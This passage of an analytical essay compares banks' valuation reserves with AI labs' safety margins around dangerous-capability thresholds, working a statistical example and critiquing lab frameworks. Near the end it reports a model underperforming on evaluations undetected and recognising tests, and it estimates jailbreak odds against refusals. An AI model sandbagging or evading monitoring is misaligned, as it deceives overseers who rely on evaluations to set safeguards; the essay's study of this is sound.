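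12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 10 months.

At double that pace, it lasts about five months.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. It admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's scores. Anthropic was honest about this, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a lab has kept to an informal estimate.

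Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the company next assesses it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. The response can include changing the threshold if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The company can also change the threshold when progress speeds up and the existing buffer looks too small.

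Some alarms will be false, so a lab needs a way to adjust the threshold that triggers them. But if the people who want to release the model can move the threshold after an alarm goes off, they are like a trader who can shrink his own reserve. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

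In April 2026 Google DeepMind also introduced "tracked capability levels" for some risks, which are set below the critical levels and call for proportionate safeguards. This system is more like a bank's reserve than a single threshold is, because a moderate concern has moderate consequences. With a single threshold, a lab might face no consequences if the estimate is 29% and a long delay if it is 30%, which gives the lab a strong reason to argue about one percentage point.

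OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a danger level. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It promises to take this uncertainty into account but gives no formula for doing so.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must compare their risk estimates with measurable criteria set beforehand, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu commits signatories to using the result to decide whether to go ahead with a model. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak elicitation, where tests fail to bring out everything a model can do, but each company chooses the size of its margin.

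### A score of 24% against a threshold of 30%

Suppose a lab's developers report that a model succeeded on 18 of 100 dangerous tasks, and the lab's danger threshold is a success rate of 30%. The verification team elicits the model's abilities better and gets 24. Both scores are below the threshold, but 100 tasks are only a sample of what the model might attempt. The standard error of the team's result is

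√(0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

A one-sided 90% upper bound is 1.28 standard errors above the score:

24% + 1.28 × 4.3 ≈ 29.5%.

The model is still just under the threshold. The team then adds 3 points for elicitation methods that it hasn't tried but an attacker might. The total is 32.5%, so the lab treats the model as over the threshold and applies the stronger safeguards.

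The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, that they fairly represent the danger the threshold describes, and that the model tried its best. It also assumes that the team's 24 successes were genuine. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Final figure | Against the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | Over |
| No allowance for untried elicitation | 29.5% | Under |
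| No allowance for sampling error | 27.0% | Under |
| The developers' 18% instead of the team's 24% | 25.9% | Under |
| The same 24% on 400 tasks | 29.7% | Under |
| 20 groups of five tasks, where the model solves all or none of each group | 39.2% | Over |

Without the 3 points, the model would be under the threshold. Several other changes would also bring it under, but the team measured the score, and the sampling error follows from that measurement. The 3 points are a judgement, and any figure above about half a point would have put the model over.

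The statistical bound is so close to 30% that the choice of formula matters. If the true success rate were 30%, the model would solve 24 or fewer of 100 tasks about 11% of the time. An exact calculation therefore puts the 90% bound just above 30%, at about 30.4%, without any allowance for elicitation. The lab should choose the formula before it sees the score.

It could base the allowance on its record with earlier models. Suppose that, in the six months after the team tested each of ten earlier models, somebody beat the team's score by

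0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8 points.

The average is 2.7, so 3 points is about what the lab should expect. An allowance of 5 would have been enough for nine of the ten models, which is closer to the standard EU banks have to meet. The record would be less useful for a new model very different from the earlier ones.

The lab could also reduce the margin by gathering better evidence, as a bank reduces its deduction by finding better prices. If the lab declares a larger test of 400 tasks in advance and the model again scores 24%, the total falls to 29.7%. But more tasks reduce only the sampling error. To justify a smaller elicitation allowance, the team would have to try some of the methods it had left out.

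Treating the model as over the threshold helps only if the safeguards work, so claims about safeguards need margins too. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and monitoring behind the refusals. But the lab should estimate the strength of its protections as cautiously as it estimates the model's abilities.

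### Who pays and who can release the margin

| | Bank's reserve | Lab's safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| What the doubt reduces | The desk's reported profit, or the bank's capital under the 90% test | Room below the danger threshold, and then computing power, time or access to the model |
| Who pays | The traders and the bank's shareholders | The lab, and customers whose legitimate work the safeguards block |
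| Who can release it | A control group outside the desk | Usually the lab's executives |
| On what evidence | Narrower quotes, a smaller position, a new market | More tests, stronger elicitation, tests of the safeguards |
| What is left after a failure | Money to absorb the loss | Usually nothing set aside for it |

A bank's reserve reduces the profit of the desk that holds the position. At a lab, the company as a whole pays for extra monitoring, so developers who made little effort to elicit dangerous abilities may lose nothing. The lab could instead charge the monitoring to the budget of the team that wants to release the model. That team would then have a reason to pay for more testing, but also a reason to want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, so the verification team would have to produce the scores.

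The largest difference from a bank is who can release the margin. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI itself concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. To copy a bank, a lab would let the verification team decide when the evidence justified a smaller margin.

Labs also allow themselves to reduce their precautions in response to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed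 to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic may be right about that, but it is a poor basis for a reserve. A bank can't cut its reserve on a bond because a competitor overvalues it, and EU rules on prudent valuation apply to the competitor too. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry. A voluntary margin is most likely to shrink when competition is fierce and labs have the least time to test.

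### Objections to the comparison

A bank can add up its reserves because they are all in money. A lab can't add a result 2.5 points over its hacking threshold to one 4 points over its biology threshold, or say which is worse, so it can't hold a total reserve for AI risk. It can still keep a separate margin for each threshold. It can also work out the cost of its response in dollars, but it can't compare that cost with the danger, so it can't calculate how large the margins should be in total. Margins also work only for test scores, the easiest of the three grades of safety claim to check, because a judgement that the risk from misalignment is "low" has no score to add a margin to.

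A lab could also choose the allowance that gives the answer it wants. In the example, a manager who wanted to release the model could argue for an allowance of 0.4 points. Banks have the same problem with reserves, and similar remedies would work at a lab. The verification team would set the allowance before it saw the results, publish its reasons and compare its past allowances with what later testers found. An outsider could then see if the allowance was always just small enough to permit release. These rules wouldn't stop every abuse, but the risk of abuse is mostly a reason to improve the procedure.

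A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows how bad the worst cases are. The 90% bound describes a success rate on tasks, not how much harm a model with a 32.5% success rate might do. A bank's 90% test has a milder version of this weakness, because it doesn't limit how bad the other 10% of outcomes can be. But a bank can look at past crashes, and it also holds capital for other risks. A lab can use a margin to correct for weak testing, provided it doesn't present the margin as a measure of the chance of a catastrophe or describe the result as 90% confidence that the model is safe.

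Even the correction for weak testing fails if the model hides its abilities. If a model that could solve 48% of the tasks deliberately solves only half of those, the team sees 24%, and a 3-point allowance is far too small. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes such underperformance, or for a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. But calculating that bound requires knowing how much the model held back.

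The problem may also be getting worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and expects evaluations to become more misleading. If they do, an allowance based on ten earlier models would be too small for the eleventh. A larger margin only partly answers this objection.

The last objection is that a bank's capital absorbs losses, while a safety margin only makes them less likely. If a lab's model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the extra tests and the three-week delay can't compensate the victims. A lab could buy insurance or set cash aside for smaller losses, such as the cost of repairing a hacked company's systems. No lab could cover the losses from a pandemic this way, and money couldn't make up for the deaths.

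A lab's closest equivalent to bank capital is its ability to limit harm after it starts. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they should pause the activity. A week passed before OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in, so stopping an attack within an hour or so could prevent a lot of damage. Pausing wouldn't help if the model had already given a user a weapon recipe, or if stolen weights were running on somebody else's computers.
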